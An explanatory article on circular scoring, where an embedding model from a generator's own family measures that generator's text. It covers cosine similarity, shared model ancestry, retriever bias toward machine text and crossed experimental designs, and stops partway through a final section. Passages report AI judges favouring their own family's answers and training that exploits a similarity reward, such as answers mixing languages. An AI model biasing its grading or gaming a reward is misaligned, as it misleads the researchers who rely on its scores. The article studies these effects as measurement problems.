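# Circular scoring: when one model family writes a text and measures its semantic similarity

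## What makes it circular to score text with an embedding model from the same family?

Language models produce far more text than people can read and grade, so researchers often grade it by machine. One common method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts close in meaning get similar vectors. A program then compares the generated text's vector with that of another text. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identifies cosine similarity as the most common way to make this comparison between sentences.

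Scoring is circular when the embedding model comes from the same family as the generator, the language model that wrote the text. Models in the same family may share weights, a base model or only a developer. A high score could then come from real similarity in meaning or from the models' common origin. The family effect is the part of a score that appears only when the generator and scorer come from the same family. Looking up where the models come from is enough to establish circularity, but measuring the family effect takes an experiment, and the effect could be zero or even negative.

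### From a text to a cosine

An embedding model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, computes a vector for each token that depends on the tokens around it. The model then has to produce a single vector from these. Google's Gemini Embedding averages them and passes the average through a final layer that outputs up to 3,072 numbers (Lee, Chen and colleagues, *Gemini Embedding*, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding instead appends an end marker to the text and uses the network's last-layer state at that marker, which is the only position where the state can depend on the whole text (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Qwen3 Embedding*, 2025).

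Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from –1 to 1. Suppose three answers to "When does the shop close?" had vectors of three numbers: "It closes at six" is (3, 4, 0), "Six in the evening" is (4, 3, 0) and "The shop sells bread" is (0, 3, 4). Each has length 5, since √(9 + 16) = 5. The dot product of the first two is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The first and third give 12/25 = 0.48, and the second and third give 9/25 = 0.36. OpenAI scales its vectors to length 1, so their dot product equals their cosine, as its developer guide *Vector embeddings* explains.

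What puts "It closes at six" near "Six in the evening" is training on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. For each pair the training procedure reduces the loss

–log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the cosine of the matching pair, each s⁻ is a cosine with a text that does not match, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the differences count. Matching texts move together and the rest move apart. Whoever chooses the pairs therefore decides what counts as similar, and there is no neutral choice. Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, ask whether "Jack loves Jill" and "Mary loves chocolates" are similar sentences. Their models beat earlier ones at classification and search but did worse on sentence-similarity benchmarks, possibly, they suggest, because those benchmarks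 use a definition of similarity for which their models were not optimized.

A cosine therefore has no fixed meaning outside the model that produced it. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) used two models to embed the same texts, which were several people's answers to the same prompts. The average similarity was 0.657 under OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 0.727 under BGE-M3. A high value also doesn't guarantee that two texts have the same content. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that responded to one prompt with different ideas still scored above 0.8.

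### Degrees of shared origin

The generator and scorer are most closely related when they are the same model. A generator computes hidden states for any text it reads, and a researcher can use those states as an embedding. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a predicted continuation based on the cosine similarity between its hidden states and those of the true continuation. If those states come from the model being trained, that model is both generator and scorer.

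A generator and an embedding model can share a base model, and Qwen3 Embedding is the documented case. Alibaba's engineers further trained the Qwen3 foundation models to produce embedding models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the first stage of training, they used about 150 million text pairs written by Qwen3-32B, a larger generator in the series, which drew on passages from Qwen3's own pretraining corpus. For the second stage, they kept about 12 million pairs, selecting for a cosine similarity above 0.7. So a researcher who scores Qwen3-8B's answers with the 8-billion-parameter embedding model is using two models built from the same foundation model, and the embedding model has also learned from text written by Qwen3-32B.

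How closely the embedding model and the generator are related depends on their sizes. The 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model has 28 layers and the two larger ones have 36, so the smallest cannot be a direct copy of a larger generator's weights. It shares a developer and much of its training material with a larger Qwen3 generator, but the two are less closely related than their shared name suggests.

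Google discloses a shared base in less detail. Lee and colleagues state that Gemini Embedding starts from the parameters of Gemini, Google's language model, and Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, state the same of its successor. Neither description of the architecture names a version or size of Gemini, so it is unclear how close the embedding model is to any given Gemini generator. Lee and colleagues are more specific about the data. Gemini wrote synthetic search queries and classification examples, filtered bad examples out of human-annotated datasets, and graded candidate passages to find "hard negatives", which resemble the right answer to a query but are not correct. Gemini's relevance judgments therefore helped determine which texts the embedding model places close together.

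OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022) called the company's first embedding models descendants of GPT-3, and Neelakantan and colleagues confirm that they initialized the text models with GPT weights. For the current models, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) gives dimensions, benchmark scores and prices but no base model or training data. OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* still lists these models as its newest, and the developer guide says they don't cover events after September 2021. Their age makes descent from a recent GPT generator unlikely, though they may share an older ancestor with one. When GPT-4o writes a text and text-embedding-3-small scores it, "same family" therefore means the same developer, and whether the two models are more closely related is unknown.

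Shared training data is the loosest connection between models and the hardest to trace, because one company's embedding model may learn from text that another company's generator wrote. Embedding models from different companies can also share a base model. Lee and colleagues list four (E5-Mistral, SFR-Mistral, BGE-ICL and NV-Embed) that all started from Mistral-7B, a language model from the French company Mistral. The names BGE-ICL and NV-Embed don't indicate this origin.

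### Four uses in which the problem can arise

The simplest way to score text with an embedding model is to measure its similarity to a reference answer. *MIC* (Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks whether a news image fits the claim printed with it and explains any mismatch. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B generates the explanations, which are scored by the cosine similarity of their Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B embeddings to those of reference explanations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted the references, and human annotators checked those in the test set. Using a different model family for the references helps, because texts from the same family might resemble each other in wording and content. A high similarity score would then be accurate but weak evidence of quality.

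The choice of scorer could matter most when such a study compares generators. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 23.16 for the similarity of its visual descriptions, against 20.14 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The use of a Qwen scorer could explain this three-point gap. But the Qwen model also led, by 19.06% to 11.52%, at naming the type of mismatch, a task that Zeng and colleagues mark as right or wrong without any embedding. This gives some independent support to the order of the two models, but less to the size of the similarity gap.

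Survey researchers compare a text with anchor statements, fixed sentences that each stand for one point on a rating scale. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-2.0-flash play consumers. They used text-embedding-3-small to turn the models' free-text answers into ratings from 1 to 5, a method they call semantic similarity rating (SSR). OpenAI developed both GPT-4o and the embedding model. A family effect could shift the rating up or down if it were stronger for some anchors than for others, but raising the similarity to all five equally would not change which anchor is nearest.

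A third group of studies measures diversity among outputs by averaging the cosine of every pair of answers to a prompt. For n answers there are n(n – 1)/2 pairs; the three shop answers above give (0.96 + 0.48 + 0.36)/3 = 0.60. A higher average means less diversity, so a family effect would make the generator look less diverse. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, applied the measure to 25 language models, again with text-embedding-3-small. For a single model answering one prompt 50 times, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. They also found that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models tended to score as more similar to other companies' models than the rest did. They suggested shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic text as possible causes. The use of OpenAI's embedding model is another possible cause of the GPT result, though it doesn't obviously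 explain the Qwen result.

Similarity can also serve as a reward in training, so that the score affects what the model writes. Zeng and colleagues had their model produce eight responses to each example, rewarded them partly by cosine similarity to the reference under Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and adjusted the model toward the responses with higher rewards. They reported final results under the same embedding model and included a check under other embedding models in an appendix. This design combines two overlapping problems, the shared model family and metric interference, which is the use of the same or a related metric both to shape a system and to evaluate it.

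Metric interference can occur even when the models come from different families, because training can also exploit the flaws of an unrelated scorer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Tibetan tasks with rewards from an embedding model from a different family, a Tibetan-enhanced extension of the multilingual model XLM-R. Because that model places a sentence and its translation close together, a reward for similarity alone could favour answers that mixed languages, so they added a rule that checks the script.

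### What "inflated" can mean

People who worry about circular scoring usually say that it inflates results, but "inflates" can refer to three different faults. Suppose two generators, A and B, should receive average similarity scores of 0.80 and 0.82, and the embedding model adds 0.05 to the scores of text from its own family.

If A and B both belong to the embedding model's family, they score 0.85 and 0.87. Both averages are too high, but B still correctly ranks above A. The inflated scores weaken claims that depend on their level, such as that outputs pass a threshold of 0.8 or come close to human answers.

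If only A belongs to the embedding model's family, A scores 0.85 against B's 0.82, and the ranking is wrong. With a family effect of 0.01, B would have stayed ahead. The effect reverses the ranking only when it is larger than the gap between the generators, so even a small effect can reverse a close ranking.

The study also understates its uncertainty. Suppose the researcher scores 400 texts from A and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√400 = 0.005, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.86, which excludes A's correct score of 0.80. Scoring more texts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The interval accounts for chance variation in the texts A wrote but not for the choice of embedding model, and the study used only one. The calculated interval can be too narrow even if the family effect is zero, because it has to include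 the uncertainty about that effect until someone measures it.

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement in psychology, explains why the scorer of a response should be independent of its producer. The theory treats an observed score as a true value plus an error, and assumes that errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated with the true value and with the errors of other measurements. Under those assumptions, averaging repeated measurements helps because errors in different directions cancel. A scorer that shares an origin with the producer may break these assumptions by erring in the same direction every time it scores that producer's text. Repeating the measurement with the same scorer then gives scores that agree closely but are all off by the same amount.

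Models trained on overlapping web text can't be completely independent, but a researcher can still pick scorers whose errors are less likely to correlate with the generator's. Davey and colleagues warn that a diversity score from a single embedding model may reflect that model's training corpus rather than the diversity of the texts. They chose their additional embedding models by lineage. BGE-M3 shares no lineage with any of the five generator families they tested, and Qwen3-Embedding shares lineage with one.

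## How could shared ancestry change a similarity score?

Choosing a scorer from another lineage, as Davey and colleagues did, helps only if lineage can affect cosine similarity. There are two plausible ways it could. First, an embedding captures some of a text's style along with its content, and texts from one generator tend to share a style. Second, an embedding model's training can lead it to give some kinds of text higher scores than their meaning warrants. Comparisons of machine text with human text provide good evidence for both. A family effect also requires one of these influences to be stronger when the generator and the embedding model are related.

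### Style inside the vector

Language models have recognizable writing habits. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, found that they could treat each model as an author with its own style. A simple classifier that counted short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech identified machine text about as well as much more complex neural networks. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned an embedding model to tell apart answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The fine-tuned model identified the correct source for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% even after another language model rephrased or translated the answers.

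Fine-tuning changes the embedding model, so this result shows that the texts contain the signal, but it doesn't show whether ordinary embeddings do. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary embeddings in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They gave 799 prompts to eight generators from eight families and embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, without fine-tuning it. Maier and colleagues used the same embedding model for survey ratings, and Jiang and colleagues used it to measure diversity. A simple classifier (logistic regression) given only the vectors correctly identified the source of 66.0% of the answers, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

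Subtracting the average of the eight generators' vectors for each prompt, which removes what the answers had in common, raised accuracy from 66.0% to 83.8%. Altering the texts instead lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 50.9% when the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation were removed, to 57.8% when a language model paraphrased the whole answer, and to 41.9% when both were done. So the signal comes partly, but not entirely, from surface form.

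What remains may reflect content rather than style, because generators also differ in what they say. One may recommend the same three books to everybody. Two answers with the same recommendations are similar in meaning, so a high cosine between them is correct. The results by type of task fit this explanation. With all their text measures combined, Modarres and colleagues identified the source of 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice but only 35.9% of rewritten texts, where the prompt largely fixes the content. Shared habits of style or content are therefore likely to matter more for open-ended answers than for rewrites.

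Related generators also tend to resemble each other. Using the same kind of vectors, the classifier could tell two Llama models apart only 55% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If one Llama model writes a reference answer and another writes the answer under test, the two texts may share much of their style. Related models don't always resemble each other, however. Modarres and colleagues also compared a Mistral model with a smaller model distilled from it (trained to imitate its outputs) and could tell them apart 99.6% of the time.

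These accuracies don't measure how much style contributes to a cosine. A classifier can rely on the few directions that separate the sources, while a cosine is computed from all 1,536 numbers in the vector. Style could therefore be easy to detect and still have almost no effect on similarity.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, measured how wording affects cosine similarity, using a small embedding model built on Qwen3. Each test compared an original text with a near-copy containing one wrong fact, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium", and with a faithful rewrite in different words. The near-copy scored higher in 99.58% of 8,327 cases, with an average cosine of 0.9919, compared with 0.8269 for the rewrites. This overstates the role of style, because the rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, and the gap grew with their length. The near-copies also kept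 nearly all of the original content. Wording rarely outweighs a change of subject. On another dataset, the same model scored a restyled version of a text above a text with different content 99.87% of the time.

Other evidence suggests that the style component is small. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) tested 40 models on tasks that depend on style, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 34.7 out of 100, slightly below the 36.5 achieved by counting function words such as "the" and "you". The best model designed for style scored 50.8. Embedding models built for meaning do poorly at recognizing style, so style may have little influence on the cosine in many comparisons, though it could still matter when two generators' scores are close.

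### A worked example

A simple model shows what a shared style would do. It represents the content of each of two texts by a vector of length 1, with an assumed cosine of 0.6 between the two vectors. It then adds the same style vector to both, where the style vector has length a and is at right angles to both content vectors.

The dot product of the two texts is now 0.6 from content plus a² from style. Content and style are at right angles, so their products with each other are zero. Each text's vector has length √(1 + a²), which gives

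cos = (0.6 + a²) / (1 + a²)

With a = 0.5, the cosine is 0.85/1.25 = 0.68. The similarity score has risen by 0.08, although the texts are no closer in meaning.

Now suppose only one text has the style, as when a researcher compares a machine answer with a human reference. The dot product stays at 0.6 but one vector gets longer, so the cosine falls to 0.6/√1.25, or about 0.54. If the human text has its own style, equally large and at right angles to the machine's, both vectors get longer and the cosine falls to 0.6/1.25 = 0.48.

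Shared style raises the similarity between two machine texts and can lower a machine text's similarity to a human reference. It could therefore make a generator look worse in a study that compares its answers with human references, and better in a study that uses references from a related generator. Circular scoring can inflate or deflate results, depending partly on whether a human or a related model wrote the references.

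The error is also smaller when the contents are more similar. If the cosine between the contents is c, shared style adds a²(1 – c)/(1 + a²) to the score. With a = 0.5, a pair at 0.2 rises to 0.36, but a pair at 0.9 rises only to 0.92. The gap between the two pairs shrinks from 0.70 to 0.56, so shared style makes differences in content look smaller.

Any embedding model that registers style would produce the errors described so far, whatever its family. A family effect arises only if *a* depends on which embedding model does the scoring. Suppose *a* is 0.5 under an embedding model from the generator's family and 0.3 under an unrelated one. Two texts from that generator then score 0.68 under the related model and 0.63 under the unrelated one, a family effect of about +0.05. If one of those texts is instead compared with a human reference that has no style component, the scores are 0.54 and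 0.57, and the family effect is about –0.04. The signs would reverse if training had made the related model less sensitive than the unrelated one to the family's style.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, embedded human passages and machine rewrites of them, then subtracted each human vector from its machine counterpart. The differences pointed in similar directions far more often than chance would produce, and the average direction was similar across datasets. This supports a common machine-style component. But much of what changes when a machine rewrites a passage is specific to that passage. In one fact-checking dataset, the cosine between each passage's difference and the common direction averaged only 0.15, and for one passage it was –0.22.

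### How training can favour machine text

The clearest evidence that training matters comes from search. A search system can use an embedding model as a retriever. The retriever embeds the query and every passage, then ranks the passages by similarity to the query. Source bias is the tendency of such a system to rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. Each dataset paired human passages with Llama 2 rewrites meant to keep the meaning. For each query, they took the top five results, gave more weight to higher positions and subtracted the machine passages' share of the weight from the human passages' share. The difference ranges from –1, when all five are machine text, to +1, when all five are human.

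Five of the retrievers were trained on queries for which annotators had marked the relevant passages. They favored machine text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, and the result was statistically significant in 61. Another five were general-purpose embedding models, the kind researchers use to score generated text. Their results were mixed: GTE favored machine text on 13 datasets, while BCE favored human text on 12. The last three retrievers, trained without relevance labels, also had mixed results. Embedding models therefore do not all favor machine text.

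To test whether relevance training causes the preference, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the three unlabelled retrievers on MS MARCO, a large, widely used collection of search queries and passages. On MS MARCO itself, Contriever moved from +0.280 to +0.012, which means human passages' share of the weighted top five fell from 64% to just under 51%. SimCSE moved from +0.384 to –0.053. The shift toward machine text has exceptions, although Huang and colleagues describe it as consistent. On the HotpotQA dataset, Contriever moved toward human text, from –0.273 to –0.004. Fine-tuning seems to replace varied starting preferences with a mild lean toward machine text, rather than adding a fixed amount of bias.

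Their explanation is that relevant passages differ from other passages in more than relevance. In MS MARCO, the passages that annotators marked as relevant are more predictable and use slightly more specific words than the rest. Llama 2's rewrites differ from the human originals in the same two ways. Training on matching and non-matching texts can pick up such differences. In the ideal case, the score it learns for a passage d and a query q is

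s(q, d) = log [ p(d | q, match) / p(d | q, non-match) ] + C(q)

where C(q) is the same for every passage. Any property that is more common among matches than among non-matches raises the score, even if it has nothing to do with the query.

If this explanation is right, the bias should shrink when matches and non-matches are equally polished. Huang and colleagues trained retrievers with three sets of non-matches. When the set contained only passages that annotators had marked as relevant to other queries, the average bias was –0.023. When they added passages that a search had picked out as hard to distinguish from the right answer, the bias grew to –0.097, and with only those hard passages it was –0.109. This order fits the explanation, but the change also made the training task harder, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects.

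They also removed the common machine-style direction from the passage vectors, much like setting a to zero in the worked example. Averaged over the 14 datasets, the bias fell to 13% of its original size for one retriever but only to 68% for another. Length explains part of the remaining bias, because Llama 2's rewrites were usually shorter than the originals. Using longer rewrites reduced the bias, but the relevance-trained retrievers still favoured machine text on most datasets.

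Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, changed the training text. They used SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and evidence, and NQ320K, a question-answering dataset, each with human passages and Llama 2 rewrites. They measured how well a retriever ranked the right passage first, separately for the human and machine versions, and expressed the gap as a percentage of the two scores' average. On SciFact, Contriever without relevance training scored 27.7 for human passages and 22.7 for machine passages, a gap of +19.9%. After training on MS MARCO, it scored 24.0 for human passages and 31.0 for machine passages, a gap of –25.5%.

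| What Contriever was fine-tuned on | Gap on SciFact | Gap on NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no relevance training) | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| MS MARCO | –25.5% | –22.6% |
| The same dataset, human passages | –16.5% | +96.4% |
| The same dataset, Llama 2 rewrites | –57.1% | –49.7% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to circular scoring because they differ mainly in who wrote the training passages. On NQ320K, switching from human passages to machine rewrites turned a very strong preference for human text into a strong preference for machine text. The change was largest for Contriever. Across four retrievers and both datasets, training on machine text led to a preference for machine text in seven of eight cases, though two of those preferences were below 6%. In the eighth case, the retriever favoured human text by 16.1%.

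Qwen3 Embedding and Gemini Embedding both learned partly from text that their own families' generators wrote, which could create a family effect. But the formula above suggests that training shouldn't reward Qwen3-32B's style if it is equally common among matches and non-matches, because it then doesn't help tell them apart. Xion and Nejdl's results suggest that a shift may occur even then. If their non-matches came from the same Llama 2 corpus as their matches, the formula gives no reason to expect a shift, yet most of the retrievers ended up favouring Llama 2's text. Perhaps a retriever becomes better at matching queries to the kind of text it has trained on.

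### Do embedding models reward predictable text?

An earlier explanation of source bias focuses on predictability alone. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and perplexity summarizes these probabilities over a text of n words:

perplexity = exp[ –(1/n) Σ log p(word | earlier words) ]

More predictable text has lower perplexity. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and at 1/5 it is 5. Generators mostly choose likely words, so their text tends to have lower perplexity than human text. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposed that retrievers give higher scores to text with low perplexity.

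A generator chooses words to which it assigns high probability, so its text should be especially predictable to models that share its weights. If an embedding model inherits those probabilities in some form and gives predictable text higher similarity scores, text from related generators will have an advantage.

Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Rewrites made at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, as measured by the older language model BERT, and received higher relevance scores from a retriever called ANCE. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below –0.8 on all three datasets. They attribute the link to how retrievers are trained. Most start as language models, and in a simplified mathematical case, the adjustments that improve word prediction also tend to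 improve retrieval.

Wang and colleagues then tried to estimate the causal effect of perplexity on relevance scores with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity from whether a human or a machine wrote it, and the second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, 10 showed a significant negative effect. They call the effect relatively weak, but note that even a slight advantage can change a ranking.

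The regression is less informative than it looks. Because the first stage uses only one yes-or-no variable, the estimated effect is simply

(machine score – human score) / (machine perplexity – human perplexity)

with each term an average. Machine text has lower perplexity, so the result is negative whenever a retriever scores machine text higher, whatever the reason. The method assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity, which is the point in question.

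Xion and Nejdl tested the hypothesis on individual pairs of passages. They attached a word-prediction layer to each retriever to measure perplexity from the retriever's own internal states. Then they counted how often the more predictable of two versions of a passage also received the higher relevance score. If the hypothesis were right, the rate would be well above 50%. On SciFact, the rate for Contriever was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% after it, and the other rates were close to 50% or below it. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, but the word-prediction layer may not measure predictability well, because it came from the original BERT and later training had changed the network beneath it.

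Huang and colleagues avoided that weakness by measuring perplexity with a separate model, Llama 3. Across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score ranged from –0.033 to –0.021 for the five relevance-trained retrievers. The correlations are negative, as the hypothesis predicts, but even the strongest accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Most of that variation probably comes from whether the passage answers the query, so perplexity could still matter more when two passages have the same meaning.

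These tiny correlations are compatible with the –0.8 that Wang and colleagues found by correlating averages over many passages. Averaging cancels out most of the differences between individual passages, so even a slight tendency can produce a strong correlation. Changing the temperature also affects word choice in ways other than predictability. Predictability may contribute a little to source bias, but it doesn't appear to be the main cause.

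Predictability could have a large effect on similarity scores without favouring one family. Huang and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B to measure the perplexity of Llama 2's rewrites. In all 12 text collections, the rewrites had lower perplexity than the human originals (11.14 against 15.04 on MS MARCO, for example), so they were more predictable even to a model from another company. Perplexity could cause a family effect only if the gap between generated and human text were larger when measured by a model from the generator's own family.

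### Machine text in general, or the scorer's own family?

These search experiments show a preference for machine text in general, but they don't show that an embedding model prefers text from its own family. The relevance-trained retrievers in Huang and colleagues' study are built on BERT and similar small models, which share neither weights nor a developer with Llama 2. When the researchers replaced Llama 2's rewrites with Qwen3-32B's, the five retrievers still favored machine text, in all 25 combinations of retriever and dataset. If someone had tested only a Qwen embedding model on Qwen text and found the same preference, they could easily have mistaken it for a family effect.

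Xion and Nejdl come closer to testing the effect of shared training data, since their retrievers were trained on Llama 2's text and then ranked its text higher. But Llama 2 wrote all of the machine text in the test, so their results can't show whether the retrievers had learned to favour Llama 2's writing or machine writing of any kind.

High similarity between texts from the same generator isn't evidence of a family effect. Sun and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts using BERTScore, a metric that compares the embeddings of individual words. The average score was 0.482 for pairs from the same generator and 0.220 for pairs from different generators. But a simple measure of shared words, which uses no embedding model, showed the same pattern, at 0.660 and 0.499. Answers from the same generator do resemble each other, so an unrelated scorer should also rate them as more similar.

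Researchers have reported self-preference in likelihood metrics and AI judges, but those score text using word probabilities or written verdicts, not distances between vectors. Testing for self-preference in embedding models requires at least two generators and two embedding models, with only some of the pairs related. Modarres and colleagues used eight generators, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but only OpenAI's embedding model, so they couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1's writing patterns stand out more in OpenAI's vectors than in another company's.

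*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) describes a study whose data could be used to test the effect of shared ancestry. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash each rewrote 96 short French texts in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. The researchers embedded the results with 13 models, including one each from OpenAI, Mistral and Google. The embeddings retained traces of the imitated authors' styles, along with patterns specific to each generator. But the measure of how widely the texts spread out combined all 13 embedding models, so it can't show whether Mistral's embedding model, for example, embeds Mistral's text differently. Analysing the same texts separately for each embedding model would give a crossed design, in which every embedding model scores every generator.

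## How can a family effect be told apart from a real difference between generators?

A crossed design can separate the two because it changes the embedding model while the texts stay the same. The reasoning starts from an additive model of the average score that embedding model j gives to generator i:

score(i, j) = g(i) + e(j) + b × F(i, j)

Here g(i) is the quality of generator i, meaning how similar its texts really are to whatever the study compares them with. The baseline e(j) is how high embedding model j scores text in general. F(i, j) is 1 if the two models belong to the same family and 0 otherwise, so b is the family effect, the amount a match adds to the score.

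Suppose a researcher compares generators A and B using only embedding model A, which comes from generator A's family. The baseline cancels out of the gap between the two scores, leaving q + b, where q is the real difference in quality, g(A) – g(B), and b is the family effect. If the gap is 0.04, q could be 0.04 with no family effect, zero with a family effect of 0.04, or 0.06 with a family effect of –0.02. The researcher therefore can't infer a family effect from a high score given by a related embedding model, or rule one out because the gap is small.

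Research on AI judges, which are language models that grade text, provides indirect evidence, with an example of each mistake. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B compare its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, while Llama, judging the same pairs, preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. A panel of three judges from other families preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers, although its result looks like favouritism when compared only with Llama's.

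The opposite mistake appears in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges from four model families on answers from each of those families. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others suggested a bias of 16.0 percentage points for Qwen and none for Yi. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. When Awuni and colleagues held the generator fixed and compared judges, the bias was 7.6 points for both families.

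### A worked example

Now suppose the researcher adds embedding model B, from generator B's family, and scores the same texts again.

| | Generator A | Generator B | Gap (A – B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model A | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Embedding model B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Under embedding model A, generator A gets the bonus, so the gap is q + b = 0.04. Under embedding model B, generator B gets it, so the gap is q – b = 0.01. Adding the equations gives 2q = 0.05, so q = 0.025. Subtracting them gives 2b = 0.03, so b = 0.015. Generator A is still better without the bonus, but using only embedding model A overstates its lead by 60%.

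Embedding models have different baselines, so holding the generator fixed isn't enough to isolate a family effect. Generator A's texts score 0.12 higher under embedding model A than under embedding model B, but 0.105 of that is the difference in baselines. Holding the generator fixed worked in the judge experiment because every judge had the same total amount of support to distribute, so none could give more support overall.

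Without a full crossed design, *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) could not rule out the possibility that a Qwen embedding model exaggerated how alike generated answers were. Liu took ten answers from Mistral-7B to each of 50 questions and counted the questions for which all ten fell into a single cluster. With a cosine cut-off of 0.85, the share was 78% under Qwen3-Embedding and 92% under Nomic-embed-text, which is unrelated to Qwen. Liu concluded that this "decisively rules out" the bias. But neither embedding model is related to Mistral, so b affects neither number. The difference between them reflects only how the two models score Mistral's text, and the same cut-off is not equally strict under both. Testing for the bias would have required a Qwen generator as well.

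The worked example uses four numbers to estimate four quantities (an overall level, a quality gap, a baseline gap and a bonus), so the model fits perfectly whether or not it is right. It assumes that the bonus is the same size in both families, but among Awuni and colleagues' judges the bonus ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. If the bonuses differ, the equations become q + b(A) = 0.04 and q – b(B) = 0.01. These hold for a quality gap of 0.01 with bonuses of 0.03 and 0, and also for a quality gap of 0.04 with bonuses of 0 and 0.03. The average bonus is always 0.015, but the equations don't determine the quality gap.

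A third embedding model, related to neither generator, can resolve this. If it treats both generators alike, its gap equals q, and the two bonuses can then be calculated. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) illustrates the value of unrelated scorers in a different setting, where language models answered questions using summaries written by either a Gemma or a Llama model. A smaller Gemma model did better with Gemma's summaries, but so did Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, so the advantage was not specific to the Gemma family.

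### More models or more texts?

With five generators and five embedding models, each related to one generator, b is the average of the five matching scores minus the average of the other twenty. The same rule gives 0.755 − 0.740 = 0.015 in the example above. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applied this method to an earlier experiment in which five language models chose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of products, papers and films. To test whether the bonus could be a coincidence, Żatuchin matched models to generators in all 120 possible ways and counted how often the bonus was at least as large as the original.

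With only two families there are two possible assignments, so the smallest p-value this test can give is 1/2. Two embedding models are enough to estimate b, but not to show that ancestry explains it, because embedding model A might suit generator A's texts for some other reason.

Żatuchin estimated a bonus of 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from –0.8 to 4.6, so the data didn't establish that models favour their own text. Treating each of the 21,828 choices as independent would have made the effect look highly significant. That would have been a mistake, because some pairs of models differed from the additive prediction by more than chance variation in the choices could explain, and collecting more choices from the same models doesn't reduce that variation. Żatuchin calculated that a five-by-five design with 200 choices per pair had a 66% chance of detecting a true bonus of five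 points. Raising the number of choices to 3,000 per pair increased this to 85%, and using eight models instead of five, still with 200 choices per pair, increased it to 86%. For a researcher with a limited budget, adding model families is therefore a better first step than adding texts.

### Differences that look like a family effect

The additive model allows embedding models to have different baselines but wrongly assumes that they spread scores equally widely. Hugging Face's documentation page for one embedding model, *E5-large*, gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual range of its cosines and advises users to rely on their order instead of their absolute values. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found that randomly paired Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.520 under the embedding model BGE and 0.111 under mpnet.

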